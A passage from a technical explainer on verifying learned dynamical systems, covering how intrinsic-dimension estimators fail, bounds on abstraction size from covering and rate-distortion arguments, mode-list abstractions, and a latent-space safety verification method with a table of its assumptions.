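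Ivashkov and colleagues also trained models with 192 latent numbers on four standard control tasks. In each case the variance fell sharply after the first few directions, but the number of directions did not always match the number of dimensions. Reacher, for example, is an arm with two joints, so two angles fix its position, yet its latent states varied appreciably in four directions. An angle returns to its starting value after a full turn, so it is naturally represented as a circle, which is one-dimensional but spans two directions. PCA counts the directions of the smallest flat space that nearly contains the data, so it overestimates the dimension of a curved set.

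The estimate can also be too low if it leaves out the smaller directions. In Push-T, an agent pushes a T-shaped block across a table. The two largest directions encode the agent's position, while the block's position and orientation contribute to many smaller ones. A small network trained on the latent states could recover the block's position almost perfectly (R² = 0.98, where 1 is perfect) and its orientation fairly well (0.88). Keeping only the two largest directions would lose the information needed to track the block reliably.

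For the same reason, "most of the variance" is a weaker finding than it sounds. In *Bilinear World Models*, Pariente, Boero and colleagues (2026) trained a model with simpler latent dynamics on the same four tasks, again with 192 latent numbers, and reported that most of the variance lies in about as many directions as there are action dimensions. This suggests that the latent space is organised around what the agent can control, but it doesn't limit how much the remaining directions can affect what happens next.

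Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, tested whether a high-variance subspace captures the right dynamics. They trained 35 versions of a world model on a pendulum, with latent vectors of 128 to 1,024 numbers. For each version, they selected enough principal directions to cover 99% of the variance in the encoder's response to small changes of state. They then altered the latent state within that subspace, ran the model, and compared the outcome with a simulator. After ten steps, the average error ranged from 1.29 to 1.61 times the size of the true response, depending on the training settings, whereas predicting no response would have given an error of 1.

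Part of that error may come from the linear map used to translate latent states back into observations, and from testing on states far from the training data. The paper acknowledges that the model may encode the relevant dynamics nonlinearly or outside the chosen subspace. If so, a verifier that kept only that subspace would have discarded those dynamics.

All of these environments have few degrees of freedom because their programmers designed them that way. The dot has two coordinates, and Reacher has two joints. Recovering those numbers from pixels is a real achievement and shows that training can remove redundant variables, but it doesn't show that the world outside the simulator has few dimensions. A large video model trained on street scenes would have to deal with cyclists, dogs, doors and traffic lights. Each pedestrian who can walk freely adds two coordinates of position and two of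 velocity, so a single busy junction could have hundreds of dimensions in such a model, unless the encoder dropped most of the people.

### Hidden activations and weights

Other measurements concern networks that recognise images and don't predict how anything moves. A network's activations are the numbers that its units output for a given picture. *IDEST* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) estimated the dimension of the final activations of 33 pretrained vision models. Models whose final activations had a lower dimension tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of about −0.8 on each of four image collections.

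They used a different estimator, based on the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest network of straight links that connects all the points. If the points lie on a thread, adding more hardly changes the tree's total length. If they lie on a sheet, having four times as many points halves the gaps between them, so the total length doubles. In d dimensions the length grows like n^((d−1)/d), where n is the number of points. If m is the slope of log length against log n, the dimension is 1/(1 − m).

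Mordacq and colleagues also followed one model, DINO, through its training. Its estimated intrinsic dimension fell while its effective rank, a measure of how evenly the activations spread over flat directions, rose. The activations settled onto a set with fewer dimensions that curved through more of the surrounding space, so a count of principal components would have shown the opposite trend from a count of intrinsic dimensions. This matters for building cells because it is easy to put a grid on a flat subspace, but a grid on a strongly curved surface first needs a map of the surface.

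None of these figures describes the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Other research estimates the dimension of the path that the weights follow during training, which Mordacq and colleagues distinguish from the dimension of the activations. Neither dimension determines the other. Suppose someone trains a series of networks on pendulums with longer and longer rods, and the trained weights happen to lie along a single curve. The set of trained weights is then one-dimensional, even though each pendulum's states fill two dimensions. A verifier checks one finished network, whose weights no longer change, so a low-dimensional training path doesn't reduce the number of states the verifier has to cover.

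### When the estimators go wrong

The most striking recent failure of these estimators is in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026). Before estimating the dimension of some small networks' activations, Adly tested the estimators on spheres of known dimension, using 500 points per test in a 32-dimensional space, with noise of size 0.05 in every direction. TwoNN estimated the dimension of a one-dimensional set as 18.7. For true dimensions from 1 to 8, its estimates were too high by factors of roughly 2 to 18. The average error exceeded a limit Adly had set in advance, so the paper draws no conclusions from its estimates for the networks.

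On a one-dimensional sphere, which is a circle, of radius 1, 500 points lie about 0.013 apart. Noise of 0.05 in each of 32 directions moves a typical point by about 0.28, more than 20 times that distance. Which point is the nearest neighbour therefore depends mainly on the noise, which has 32 dimensions. TwoNN's estimate is in a sense correct at that scale, since the circle becomes visible only at distances well above 0.28. The laser-guided robot's noisy range readings had the same effect, turning a two-dimensional sheet into a thin 26-dimensional slab.

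Very regular data can produce worse estimates than noisy data. Mordacq and colleagues placed up to 200 points at equal intervals along a helix, a one-dimensional curve. The Levina–Bickel estimate never converged to 1, and the TwoNN estimate grew without limit as they added points, but the spanning-tree estimator gave the correct dimension. TwoNN fails in the same way on a straight line, because every point except the two ends has two nearest neighbours at the same distance, so μ = 1 and its logarithm is zero. Only the end points contribute, with ln 2 each, so the formula gives 200/(2 ln 2), or about 144, for 200 points and about 1,443 for 2,000. The Levina–Bickel formula with k = 5 gives 1.33 for a point in the middle of the line, however many points there are.

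Both neighbour-based methods assume that the points are independent random draws, but points recorded from a dynamical system often aren't. For example, a robot that drives at a constant speed and saves its state ten times a second produces evenly spaced points along a curve. Keeping a random tenth of the points makes the spacing irregular, which largely removes the problem.

A set can also mislead the estimators by bending more in some directions than in others, as a cylinder curves around its axis but not along it. Das, Iosue and Albert, in the 2026 version of *HomID*, built a benchmark from geometric families with this property, called anisotropy. Every point of each set has the same surroundings as every other, so uneven density can't explain the errors. The mean error was 11.5% for TwoNN, 19% for the Levina–Bickel estimator and 75% for an older method that counts pairs of nearby points.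 A sixth method, DANCo, was off by about 13 to 19% on four of the five families and by 547% on the fifth. (That one has to be an overestimate, since no estimate can be more than 100% too low.)

The methods did much worse on all but one of the five families than on spheres of the same dimension, a standard test. Das and colleagues suggest that this happens because the estimators choose neighbours by straight-line distance, which cuts across bends, so uneven bending distorts the choice. They say this explanation fits their experiments but do not claim it is complete. They also note that estimators disagree about real data such as MNIST, whose true dimension is unknown.

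Binnie and colleagues find that the best settings for one benchmark often don't carry over to other data, which limits how much tuning helps. An engineer with a new system doesn't know its true dimension, so they have to tune the estimator on other problems, which may not resemble it.

### Why high dimensions look lower

Noise and regular spacing push estimates up, but estimates for high-dimensional data are usually too low because there are too few samples. In the simplest example, from Binnie and colleagues, N points always lie in a flat space of at most N − 1 dimensions, so a hundred samples can't show more than 99 dimensions, however many the source has.

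The problem persists for much larger samples. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, N points can be mapped into a space of about 8 ln N/ε² dimensions without changing any distance between them by more than a fraction ε. For 10,000 points and ε = 0.5, that is about 295 dimensions. So 10,000 samples from a 5,000-dimensional set can have the same pairwise distances, to within 50%, as samples from a 295-dimensional set.

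Nearest-neighbour methods start to underestimate the dimension well before that. Suppose 10,000 points are scattered randomly in a 40-dimensional cube with 1-metre sides. In a space filled at that density, a ball would need a radius of about 1.3 metres to contain one neighbour on average. That is longer than the side of the cube, so a ball around any point extends outside the cube in many directions, where there are no points. As the radius r grows, the number of neighbours therefore rises more slowly than r⁴⁰, and the formula gives a dimension below 40.

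ImageNet is in this regime. If its pictures fill 43 dimensions, cutting each dimension in half gives about nine trillion cells, but there are only about 1.3 million training pictures to put in them. The true dimension could easily be higher than 43. However, Pope and colleagues mention that their estimator also has an upward bias, which grows with k, and we can't tell from the pictures alone which bias is larger.

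### Which errors endanger a proof

Overestimating the dimension wastes computation, while underestimating it can make a proof wrong. If the laser-guided robot can turn, its state has three dimensions, two for position and one for heading. With ten cells per axis, an estimate of four dimensions gives a grid of 10,000 cells when 1,000 would have been enough. An estimate of two that leaves out the heading gives only 100 cells, but the verifier then checks only one heading. It could certify a starting position as safe even though a robot facing another way would drive into a pillar.

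So the absurd estimate of 18.7 dimensions for a circle would do little harm in verification, because at worst the engineer would keep unneeded variables. An estimate of 36 for a set with 40 dimensions is more dangerous, because it looks plausible but leaves out four coordinates. Its error is 10%, which is smaller than TwoNN's average error on the benchmark of Das and colleagues.

Rounding the estimate up provides some protection, but a set with enough dimensions can still be in the wrong place. The estimate doesn't locate the set or bound how far a state can get from it. It is sensible to use the estimate to decide whether to attempt a reduction. If a recording of 50,000 variables seems to have about four dimensions, it is worth looking for four variables that explain it. A proof then has to rest on equations, or on a certified bound on whatever the four variables leave out.

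Averaging also causes underestimates, even with a perfect estimator. Most published figures are averages over all the points in a data set, but the dimension may vary across the set. Suppose a robot's state has two dimensions while it is alone in a room, which is 99% of a recording. For the other 1%, two people are walking around, which adds four more dimensions. The average dimension is 2.04, and rounding it to 2 leaves out the only part of the recording in which the robot could have hit someone.

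## Does the size of an abstraction follow intrinsic dimension?

The argument's next premise is that the number of cells depends on the dimension d of the set of states that occur, not on the number of recorded variables. This is roughly true if the cells only have to cover the set. But an abstraction also has to follow the system through time, and for that the dynamics matter at least as much as d. If nearby states move apart, even a one-dimensional system can need a million cells to follow trajectories only twenty states long. A few dozen abstract states may be enough for a system with 26 variables if nearby states converge.

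### The covering law

The covering number of a d-dimensional set grows like C/εᵈ as the radius ε of the balls shrinks. The constant C is roughly the set's volume V, meaning its length if d = 1 and its area if d = 2. To see why fewer than about V/εᵈ balls won't do, suppose that no ball of radius ε contains more than cεᵈ of the set's volume, for some constant c. Then N balls contain at most Ncεᵈ between them. If they cover the set, this total must be at least V, so

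N ≥ V/(cεᵈ)

For a straight line c is 2, and for a flat sheet it is π.

We can show that a number of this order is also enough by picking points in the set one at a time, each at least ε from all the earlier ones, until no more fit. The balls of radius ε around these points cover the set, because any uncovered point could have been added. The balls of radius ε/2 don't overlap, so if the part of the set inside each one has volume at least a fixed multiple of (ε/2)ᵈ, there are at most a constant times V/εᵈ of them.

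V can matter more than d, as it did for the ten kilometres of thread. A 1,000 km railway line has 100,000 cells at a resolution of 10 m, ten times as many as the laser-guided robot's floor has at 10 cm.

A folded curve can also look two-dimensional until the cells are very small. Suppose a robot mows a field 100 m square in parallel strips 1 m apart, so its path is about 10 km long. The path enters all 100 cells if they are 10 m squares, and all 400 if they are 5 m squares. Halving the side multiplies the count by four, as it would for the whole field. With 10 cm squares, the path enters about 100,000 of the million in the field, and with 5 cm squares about 200,000. At this scale, halving the side only doubles the count. An engineer limited to cells of a metre or more gets no benefit from the path being one-dimensional.

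Noise has the opposite effect. As with the robot's range readings, it hides the low dimension once the cells are smaller than the noise. Suppose noise gives a d-dimensional set a thickness w in each of the other n − d directions. If the cells have side s, smaller than w, covering the set takes about (w/s)ⁿ⁻ᵈ times as many cells as it would without noise. For a two-dimensional sheet among 26 variables, cells half as wide as the noise multiply the count by 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

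### An abstraction as a lossy code

A cover of the states isn't enough for an abstraction to make predictions, because a robot that starts in one small cell may end up in any of many cells. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer account for this with rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, which gives lower bounds on the average error of a code with a given number of codewords.

An abstraction can be treated as an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes a trajectory of l successive states and keeps only the cell where it starts. The decoder takes that cell and returns every path the abstraction permits from it. The rate is the logarithm of the number of cells.

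The distortion of a trajectory is its squared distance from the farthest permitted path, divided by l. The definition uses the farthest path because a verifier has to allow for the worst case. The distortion is then averaged over the possible starting states. An average distortion of 0.01 means that the farthest permitted path is typically about 0.1 away from the true trajectory at each step.

Writing a trajectory's l states one after another gives a single point with nl coordinates, where n is the dimension of the state space. The first state determines all the others, so these points form an n-dimensional set. Its volume V_l depends on the dynamics. If the system pulls neighbouring states apart, the later coordinates change quickly with the starting state, and V_l is large.

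The lower bound has two terms. When the trajectories are spread evenly over the set, one of them gives

D ≥ (1/l) × (V_l/(cN))^(2/n)

where D is the average distortion and N is the number of cells. This is the covering inequality again. The N outputs of the decoder have to cover a set of volume V_l, so their radius is typically at least (V_l/(cN))^(1/n), and the distortion is at least the square of that radius divided by l. The other term comes from the classical theory of compression and raises the bound further. For trajectories that are spread unevenly, the exponential of an entropy replaces the volume. (Entropy here measures how widely a distribution spreads, and for an even spread it is the logarithm of the volume.)

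Solving for N gives

N ≥ V_l / (c(lD)^(n/2))

so the required number of cells rises with the entropy of the trajectories as well as with the dimension. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer also derive a weaker bound that doesn't require calculating an entropy. It confirms that, for a given distortion and a finite trajectory length, the number of cells has to grow exponentially with n.

The n in these formulas is the full dimension of the state space, because the theorem assumes that the states fill all of it. The laser-guided robot's states don't fill the space of its 26 recorded variables, but the assumption holds if we describe the robot by its two position coordinates. A version of the theorem for thin sets, with d in place of n, seems provable, since the lemma behind the formula already covers m-dimensional sets inside a larger space. But it would apply only to abstractions whose cells lie on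 the thin set. To build one, an engineer has to know where the set is and prove that the dynamics never leave it.

Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer also tested the bound on a nonlinear system with three variables. They used uniform grids with 10, 20, 50 and 100 cells per axis, or up to a million cells. For trajectories of five states, the grids' distortion was generally about 100 times the bound. In three dimensions the bound falls as N^(−2/3), where N is the number of cells, so a hundredfold gap in distortion corresponds to a thousandfold gap in cells. Either a much better partition exists or the bound is loose. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer read the gap as a sign of how conservative uniform grids might be. If that is right, some of the state explosion in practice comes from using uniform grids, whatever the dimension.

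### A one-dimensional system that needs a million cells

A low dimension may help very little, as the doubling map shows. Its state is a number x between 0 and 1, and each step doubles x and drops the whole-number part. For example, 0.3 goes to 0.6, then to 0.2, then to 0.4. Two states that start a millionth apart are about a thousandth apart after ten steps and unrelated after twenty.

A trajectory of l states is the point (x, 2x, 4x, …, 2^(l−1)x), with the whole-number part removed from each coordinate. As x goes from 0 to 1, this point traces straight segments and jumps whenever a coordinate wraps round from 1 to 0. The last coordinate wraps round most often, so there are 2^(l−1) segments. Along each one the coordinates change at rates 1, 2, 4, …, 2^(l−1), so the total length of the segments is

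√(1 + 4 + 16 + … + 4^(l−1)) = √((4^l − 1)/3)

For three states this is √21, or about 4.6, and for twenty it is about 605,000.

Now cut the interval into N equal cells, with N a multiple of 2^(l−1) so that no cell contains a jump. This cuts the segments into N equal pieces, each of length a = √((4^l − 1)/3)/N. A cell's permitted paths run from one end of its piece to the other, along with some paths to the sides that are never farther away than the ends. So the farthest permitted path from any true trajectory is at the more distant end of the piece. If the trajectory lies at a random position along the piece, the distance to that end is spread evenly between a/2 and a. The average of its square is 7a²/12. Dividing by l and substituting for a gives

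D = 7(4^l − 1) / (36lN²)

Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer show that no other abstraction with the same number of cells has a lower distortion. For D to be at most 0.01 with five states, N has to be at least 63.1, and the next multiple of 16 is 64. The same calculation for longer trajectories gives:

| States in the trajectory | Segments | Total length | Cells for a distortion of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
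| 5 | 16 | 18.5 | 64 |
| 10 | 512 | 591 | 1,536 |
| 20 | 524,288 | about 605,000 | 1,048,576 |

The last count equals 2²⁰, the number of cells in a 20-dimensional grid with two cells per axis. For long trajectories, each extra state nearly doubles the number of cells, much as each extra variable multiplies the cells in a grid. This is a second kind of state explosion, caused by time instead of dimension, and a low intrinsic dimension does not prevent it.

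For a system on the same interval that never moves, l = 1 and the formula gives 7/(12N²), so eight cells are enough for a distortion of 0.01, however long the trajectory. With more variables, a static system needs only enough cells to locate its starting state, so its intrinsic dimension is a good guide to how many cells it needs.

Not every proof requires accurate prediction. A single cell is enough to prove that the doubling map never leaves the interval from 0 to 1, and proving that a turbulent liquid stays in its tank doesn't require tracking the eddies. The rate-distortion bound concerns average accuracy over all starting states, whereas a safety proof may need fine cells only near the obstacles. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer mention several existing methods that adapt the size of the cells from place to place. A large lower bound therefore shows that an abstraction with fewer cells will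 be inaccurate on average, but a particular safety proof may still succeed despite that inaccuracy.

### Stable systems

Long trajectories take much less information to describe when the system settles down. For a stable linear system, the entropy of the trajectories stays finite as their length l grows. The bound on distortion is divided by l, so it goes to zero.

Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer also describe an abstraction for exponentially stable systems, built from a Lyapunov function, which measures how far a state is from equilibrium and shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step. Suppose the function is at most 1 at the start, at least halves at every step, and is never smaller than the squared distance from equilibrium. We can divide the states into ten cells, made up of nine nested shells and a small core. The function is between 1 and 1/2 in the outermost shell, between 1/2 and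 1/4 in the next, and so on. The only arrows point inwards or from the core to itself. After nine steps every trajectory is in the core, where two states can be at most 0.09 apart, so the average distortion falls below 0.01 as the trajectories get longer. The number of cells does not depend on how many variables the system has.

This abstraction has limited use because a shell surrounds the equilibrium, so the abstraction can't distinguish a robot to the left of its target from one to the right. It can't rule out a collision with a pillar beside the target during the first nine steps. Averaging over time hides this weakness. The guarantee on distortion is about 1.8 for trajectories of 20 states, and it doesn't reach 0.01 until trajectories are about 16,000 states long.

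### Abstract states without a grid

A stronger kind of stability allows an abstraction that is accurate at every step and still needs no cells. This stability applies to switched systems, which have a finite number of modes, such as "heater on" and "heater off", and a controller that chooses among them. *Low-Complexity Quantized Switching Controllers using Approximate Bisimulation* (2012) calls such a system incrementally stable if the distance between any two trajectories "associated with the same switching signal" converges to zero. The effect of the starting state therefore fades over time, until the system's state depends almost entirely on the controller's choices.

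Researchers first used this property to justify grids. *Approximately bisimilar symbolic models for incrementally stable switched systems* (Girard, Pola and Tabuada, 2008) shows how to build an abstraction of any chosen precision ε. "Approximately bisimilar" means that the abstraction and the original system can each match every move of the other while staying within ε of each other. To prove safety with such an abstraction, an engineer enlarges the unsafe region by ε in every direction. But the abstraction's states are still grid points, so their number grows exponentially with the number of variables.

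*Symbolic Models for Stochastic Switched Systems* (Zamani, Abate and Girard, 2014) presents a second construction, which replaces the grid points with sequences of modes, and extends it to systems with random noise. Each abstract state is a list of the last N modes and stands for the state the system would reach by running through them from a fixed source state. When the controller chooses a new mode, the list drops its oldest entry and adds the new one. With m modes there are mᴺ lists, however many variables the system has.

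The required length N depends on how fast the system forgets. Suppose each step multiplies the distance between two trajectories by q, which is less than 1, and let E be the farthest that the system can move from the source state in one step. Dropping the oldest mode from the list introduces an error of up to E, which shrinks to Eqᴺ after the remaining steps. The abstraction makes a new error of this size at every step, while its earlier errors keep shrinking by the factor q. The total never exceeds Eqᴺ/(1 − q). To keep that below ε without noise, we need

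N ≥ ln[E/((1 − q)ε)] / ln(1/q)

Ten times the precision therefore adds a fixed number of modes to the list, and that number is small if the system contracts quickly. If the system contracts half as fast, meaning that ln(1/q) is half as large, the list's length N at least doubles. The number of lists is exponential in N, so it is at least squared.

Strong contraction can keep the abstraction small. Suppose a system has 26 variables and two modes, and each step cuts the distance between trajectories to a quarter. After five steps, two trajectories with the same modes are less than a thousandth of their original distance apart. The 2⁵ = 32 possible lists of five modes therefore locate every state to about a thousandth of the initial spread. A grid with similar resolution, a thousand cells on each of 26 axes, would have 10⁷⁸ cells.

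The example also has a low intrinsic dimension in the long run. The 32 lists give 32 small balls that together contain every possible state after five steps, and in general mᴺ balls of radius proportional to qᴺ are enough after N steps. By the covering law, the long-run states therefore have dimension at most ln m/ln(1/q). Here that bound is ln 2/ln 4, or one half, so the long-run states form a set of lower dimension than a curve. The cover can be built without estimating this dimension or finding the set, because the modes supply the balls and the contraction proves that they cover every long-run state.

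### Six rooms and two heaters

Zamani and colleagues tried this on a simulated building with six rooms and two heaters, at most one of which is on at a time. The state is the six room temperatures, and the three modes are either heater on or both off. The controller has to warm every room from 11.7 degrees to between 19 and 22 and keep it there. For a precision of one degree, each abstract state is a list of 13 modes, so there are 3¹³ = 1,594,323 abstract states. With the same time step, their grid method could get no more precise than 2.7 degrees because of the noise. At 2.8 degrees, it needed a spacing of 0.02 degrees and about 1.87 × 10¹⁶ grid points.

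However, the figure of 13 looks too low, because it appears to be based on a contraction rate of 0.0076 per unit of time, while the paper gives 0.0038 for this system. The lower rate agrees with the heat equations. With both heaters off, two copies of the building that differ by the same amount in every room approach each other at a rate of only about 0.0039. The controller acts every 30 units of time, so ln(1/q) is 0.0038 × 30, or 0.114, and q is about 0.89. In one step the six temperatures together move about 2.2 degrees from the source state. The formula then requires at least 27 modes even without noise, and 3²⁷ is about 7.6 trillion. That is still far fewer than the number of grid points, but several million times the published count.

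The advantage over a grid also depends on the precision. Each extra mode multiplies the number of lists by m and the error by q, whereas a grid in n dimensions needs (1/q)ⁿ times as many points for the same improvement. Zamani and colleagues therefore recommend lists of modes at fine precision only if m is at most (1/q)ⁿ. In the building, each extra mode triples the number of lists, while the same improvement only about doubles the number of grid points, so the grid is smaller at sufficiently fine precision. The number of lists grows with precision like a grid in ln m/ln(1/q) dimensions, which is about 9.6 here, more than the six variables.

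Noise also weakens the guarantee, which then limits only the average distance between the building and its abstraction. In an individual run, the two may differ by more than one degree, so the guarantee is not enough to prove that no run ever leaves the permitted range.

A more basic restriction is that many systems don't forget where they started. If two robots a metre apart receive the same driving commands, they stay a metre apart. For them q is 1, and you can't work out where either robot is from any finite list of commands. Chaotic systems are worse, and Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer cite work on abstractions that store past outputs, whose size grows exponentially with the length of the memory when the system is chaotic. The doubling map shows the same growth.

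### Linear pieces of a neural network

When the dynamics are a ReLU neural network, the network itself gives another natural way to divide the states. Each ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so the network is piecewise linear. Its input space splits into regions, and within each one the network is a linear function plus a constant. A verifier can calculate exactly where the network maps each region, so the number of regions is one measure of the verifier's work.

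Each of k units can be on or off, so there are at most 2ᵏ combinations, or about 10³⁰ for 100 units. When the units form a single hidden layer, most of these combinations are geometrically impossible. In two dimensions, each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 100 lines divide a plane into at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 regions, each with one combination. In 26 dimensions, the boundaries are 25-dimensional and the maximum number of regions is about 10²⁴.

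A low intrinsic dimension does help with this count. If the states lie on a flat two-dimensional sheet among the 26 variables, each boundary meets the sheet in at most one line (unless it contains the whole sheet). At most 5,051 of the regions then matter, however many exist elsewhere. A curved sheet can pass through more regions because the same boundary can cross it many times.

For a fixed number of units, the maximum number of regions grows exponentially with depth, but in practice deep networks seem to have far fewer. Hanin and Rolnick proved in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) that a network with random initial weights has, on average, no more regions than roughly the number of units raised to the power of the input dimension, regardless of depth. In their experiments, the count stayed close to this level during training, even when the network had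 to memorise data. The worst case of 2ᵏ is therefore a poor guide to trained networks with few inputs. But the count still grows exponentially with the number of inputs, and the result for trained networks was observed rather than proved, so a verifier has to count the regions of the particular network.

A small number of regions for one step can also grow into a large number over many steps. The doubling map has only two linear pieces, yet its trajectories of twenty states form 524,288 segments. A learned model that stretches its states in the same way would have the same problem, even with a handful of units.

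### Cell counts and computing time

A program called CoSyMA can handle millions of abstract states. Zamani and colleagues used it to build a grid abstraction of a switched system with two variables and two modes. The precision they wanted required a spacing of 0.0083 on a region measuring 10 by 8, or more than a million grid points. Each abstract state also recorded the mode and a counter with four values, because the controller had to stay in each mode for a minimum time. The resulting 9,310,320 abstract states took 22 seconds to compute on a desktop computer and 3.4 MB to store.

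This system was two-dimensional, so ten cells per axis would have given it only 100 grid cells. The table below uses that coarse grid for every dimension, which is very optimistic. It also uses the speed of the 2014 run, about 420,000 states per second, which isn't a limit on today's tools. Applying the same speed to every dimension is optimistic for the higher ones, because a box the size of one cell can overlap 2ⁿ cells of an n-dimensional grid, and the tool may have to draw an arrow to each. A box can overlap 4 cells in two dimensions and 67 million in 26.

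| Dimension | Where the figure comes from | Cells at ten per axis | Time at 420,000 cells a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Position of the laser-guided robot | 100 | Less than a millisecond |
| 13 | Short-run bound for trained policies on Cheetah | 10¹³ | About nine months |
| 26 | Recorded variables of the laser-guided robot | 10²⁶ | About 7.5 trillion years |
| 43 | Highest estimate for ImageNet photographs | 10⁴³ | About 7.5 × 10²⁹ years |

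Reducing a system from 43 dimensions to 26 saves a factor of 10¹⁷ and still leaves a grid that nobody can build.

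## Can a 26-dimensional system be verified soundly in two dimensions?

A grid over the laser-guided robot's 26 recorded variables would be too large to build, but Reed and colleagues verified a robot of this kind using a grid over only two dimensions. They trained an encoder to compress the 26 variables into a two-dimensional latent space, which they divided into cells. For about 48% of that space, they report a guarantee that the robot reaches its goal without a collision. The guarantee requires the dynamics to be smooth, which they aren't where the range readings jump, but it doesn't require the robot's states to lie on a low-dimensional set. Also, 24 of the 26 variables were redundant to begin with.

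### Why a compressed state can have many successors

An encoder that reduces dimension maps many original states to the same latent state. These original states make up the latent state's fiber. For example, if an encoder keeps only the sum of two variables, z = x + y, then the states (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) all map to the latent state 1.

Suppose that x and y both start between 0 and 1, and that every step halves x and divides y by four. The state (1, 0) moves to (0.5, 0), so its sum falls to 0.5. The state (0, 1) moves to (0, 0.25), so its sum falls to 0.25. The rest of the fiber ends up in between, so the latent state 1 can have any successor from 0.25 to 0.5. A network trained to predict a single successor would probably settle near the middle, at about 0.375, and a verifier that trusted it would miss an obstacle at 0.45. (If every step halved both variables, the sum would simply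 halve, and each latent state would have one successor.)

The remedy is to let the latent dynamics return a set:

z(k+1) ∈ g(z(k))

We find g(z) by applying the true dynamics f to every original state that encodes to z, then encoding the results. Reed and colleagues call g the inclusion dynamics. Every real trajectory has a matching latent path because g(z) always contains the encoding of the trajectory's next state.

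*S³* (2026) defines an abstraction as sound if it contains every state and one-step transition of the original system. An encoder followed by a grid can produce such an abstraction. The encoder maps each 26-dimensional state to two latent numbers, and the grid divides the latent plane into small rectangles. All the states that map to the same rectangle form one large cell in the original space. The abstraction is sound if it includes a transition for every possible move between these cells, whether or not the states that occur lie on a manifold.

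### From the encoder to a verdict

Each latent number is a convex function of the original variables, so its graph never curves downwards. Further restrictions on the encoder's weights and activations are meant to keep each fiber in one piece. Training balances five objectives. One is that states sharing a latent state should have successors close together, and another is that distances in the latent space should resemble distances in the original space. Without the distance objective, the latent space often collapsed to a point or a line in trials on a six-variable system.

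The next step is to determine which latent states are unsafe and which count as the goal. For each unsafe region, Reed and colleagues encode a large random sample of its states (200,000 in an earlier version of the paper), take the convex hull, which is the smallest convex shape containing the encoded states, and expand it by a margin ε. The expanded hull should contain every latent state that an unsafe state could map to. A latent state should count as the goal only if its whole fiber lies in the goal, so they start from the hull of encoded goal states and remove the expanded hulls of everything outside the goal.

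They learn the dynamics with a Gaussian process, which fits a function to data and gives, at every point, a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ that shrinks near the data. A Gaussian process normally predicts one value, so they add a hidden coordinate c that selects one successor from the set. In the example with the sum, c could be the value of x. The next sum, x/2 + y/4, then equals (z + c)/4. For z = 1, varying c from 0 to 1 covers the whole range from 0.25 to 0.5. For z = 0.5, it gives 0.125 to 0.375, although the true range stops at 0.25 because x can't exceed the sum. This set is too large, but it is still sound because it contains the whole true range.

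The recorded data don't include c, so another network infers it from the full original state. The Gaussian process then predicts the successor for every value of c, and the verifier expands the resulting range by a bound on the error:

error ≤ σB

Here B is an upper limit on the function's norm, which measures how sharply the function varies. If σ is 0.02 and B is 5, the true value lies within 0.1 of the prediction.

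The verifier draws an arrow from one latent cell to another whenever the expanded prediction for the first overlaps the second. It treats all latent states outside the mapped domain as a single unsafe state that nothing can leave. A model checker then labels each cell "yes" if every path from it reaches the goal safely, "no" if no path does, and undecided otherwise. Splitting cells and recomputing their arrows can settle some of the undecided ones.

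To use the result, an engineer encodes the robot's starting state and looks up the label of its cell. A "yes" applies to every original state in the cell. Reed and colleagues also want to list the original states behind a latent state. A convex encoder doesn't generally make this a convex optimisation problem, although they say it does. For example, if the encoder were x² and the latent state 1, the task would be to minimise |x² − 1|, which has separate minima at 1 and −1. The verdict doesn't depend on this step, since looking up a state only requires encoding it.

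| What the proof needs | How firmly it holds |
|---|---|
| Every original state belongs to a latent cell or to the outside state | Certain |
| The mapped regions contain all unsafe states, and only goal states count as the goal | 99% confidence for each region in an earlier version and at least 99.99% in the latest, given the conditions on sampling |
| The predicted sets contain every successor | Depends on an assumed B and an accurately learned hidden coordinate |
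| The arrows include every real transition | Certain if the predicted sets do |
| The model checker's verdict is right for the finite system | Certain |
| A "yes" applies to every original state in the cell | Certain if everything above holds |

The 99% is the confidence that the random sampling used to map each region succeeded. It doesn't mean that 1% of the robot's runs may crash. If the sampling succeeded and the other conditions hold, no run from a "yes" cell crashes. If the sampling failed, a latent region may leave out part of an obstacle, and any number of runs could hit that part. The chances of failure add up across regions, so four regions at 99% each give a joint confidence of about 96%.

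### Mapping a region from samples

Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, proved the theorem behind the expanded hulls. Let L be a Lipschitz constant of the encoder, meaning that encoding never increases the distance between two states by more than a factor of L. We cover the boundary of the original region with D balls of radius ε/(2L). Suppose each random sample has a probability of at least Λ of landing in any given ball. All M samples miss a given ball with probability at most (1 − Λ)ᴹ, so the probability that they miss at least one of the D balls is at most

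δ = D(1 − Λ)ᴹ

If the samples leave no gaps in the boundary, every boundary state lies within ε/L of a sample, and its latent state lies within ε of an encoded sample. The hull of the encoded samples, expanded by ε, then contains the whole encoded region, as long as every point on the encoded region's boundary is the encoding of a point on the original region's boundary.

This bound depends on the dimensions of both the latent space and the original space. We can count the balls in the latent space instead, where the boundary of a two-dimensional region is a curve, so D grows only like 1/ε. But the samples come from the original space, so Λ depends on that space's dimension. For a box with sides of length 1, an encoder with L = 1, and a margin of 0.02, the balls have radius 0.01. In two dimensions, about one uniform sample in 13,000 lands in the ball at a corner. With 200,000 samples, the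 chance of missing at least one of the roughly 200 balls is about 0.003%. In 26 dimensions, a sample lands in the corner ball with probability 7 × 10⁻⁶⁴, and the theorem would require more than 10⁶³ samples.

The theorem assumes that Λ is large enough. This is realistic for the robot only if we don't have to sample the whole 26-dimensional box. Reed and colleagues use known relations between the variables to sample only physically possible states. For the robot, that means choosing a position and calculating the 24 readings there, so the samples cover a two-dimensional set. The low intrinsic dimension therefore reduces the number of samples the proof needs, but it comes from known geometry rather than an estimate from data.

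With this sampling method, the theorem requires a Lipschitz constant for the whole map from position to readings to latent state. The map doesn't have one where a reading jumps, but an engineer could split each region along the jumps and map the pieces separately.

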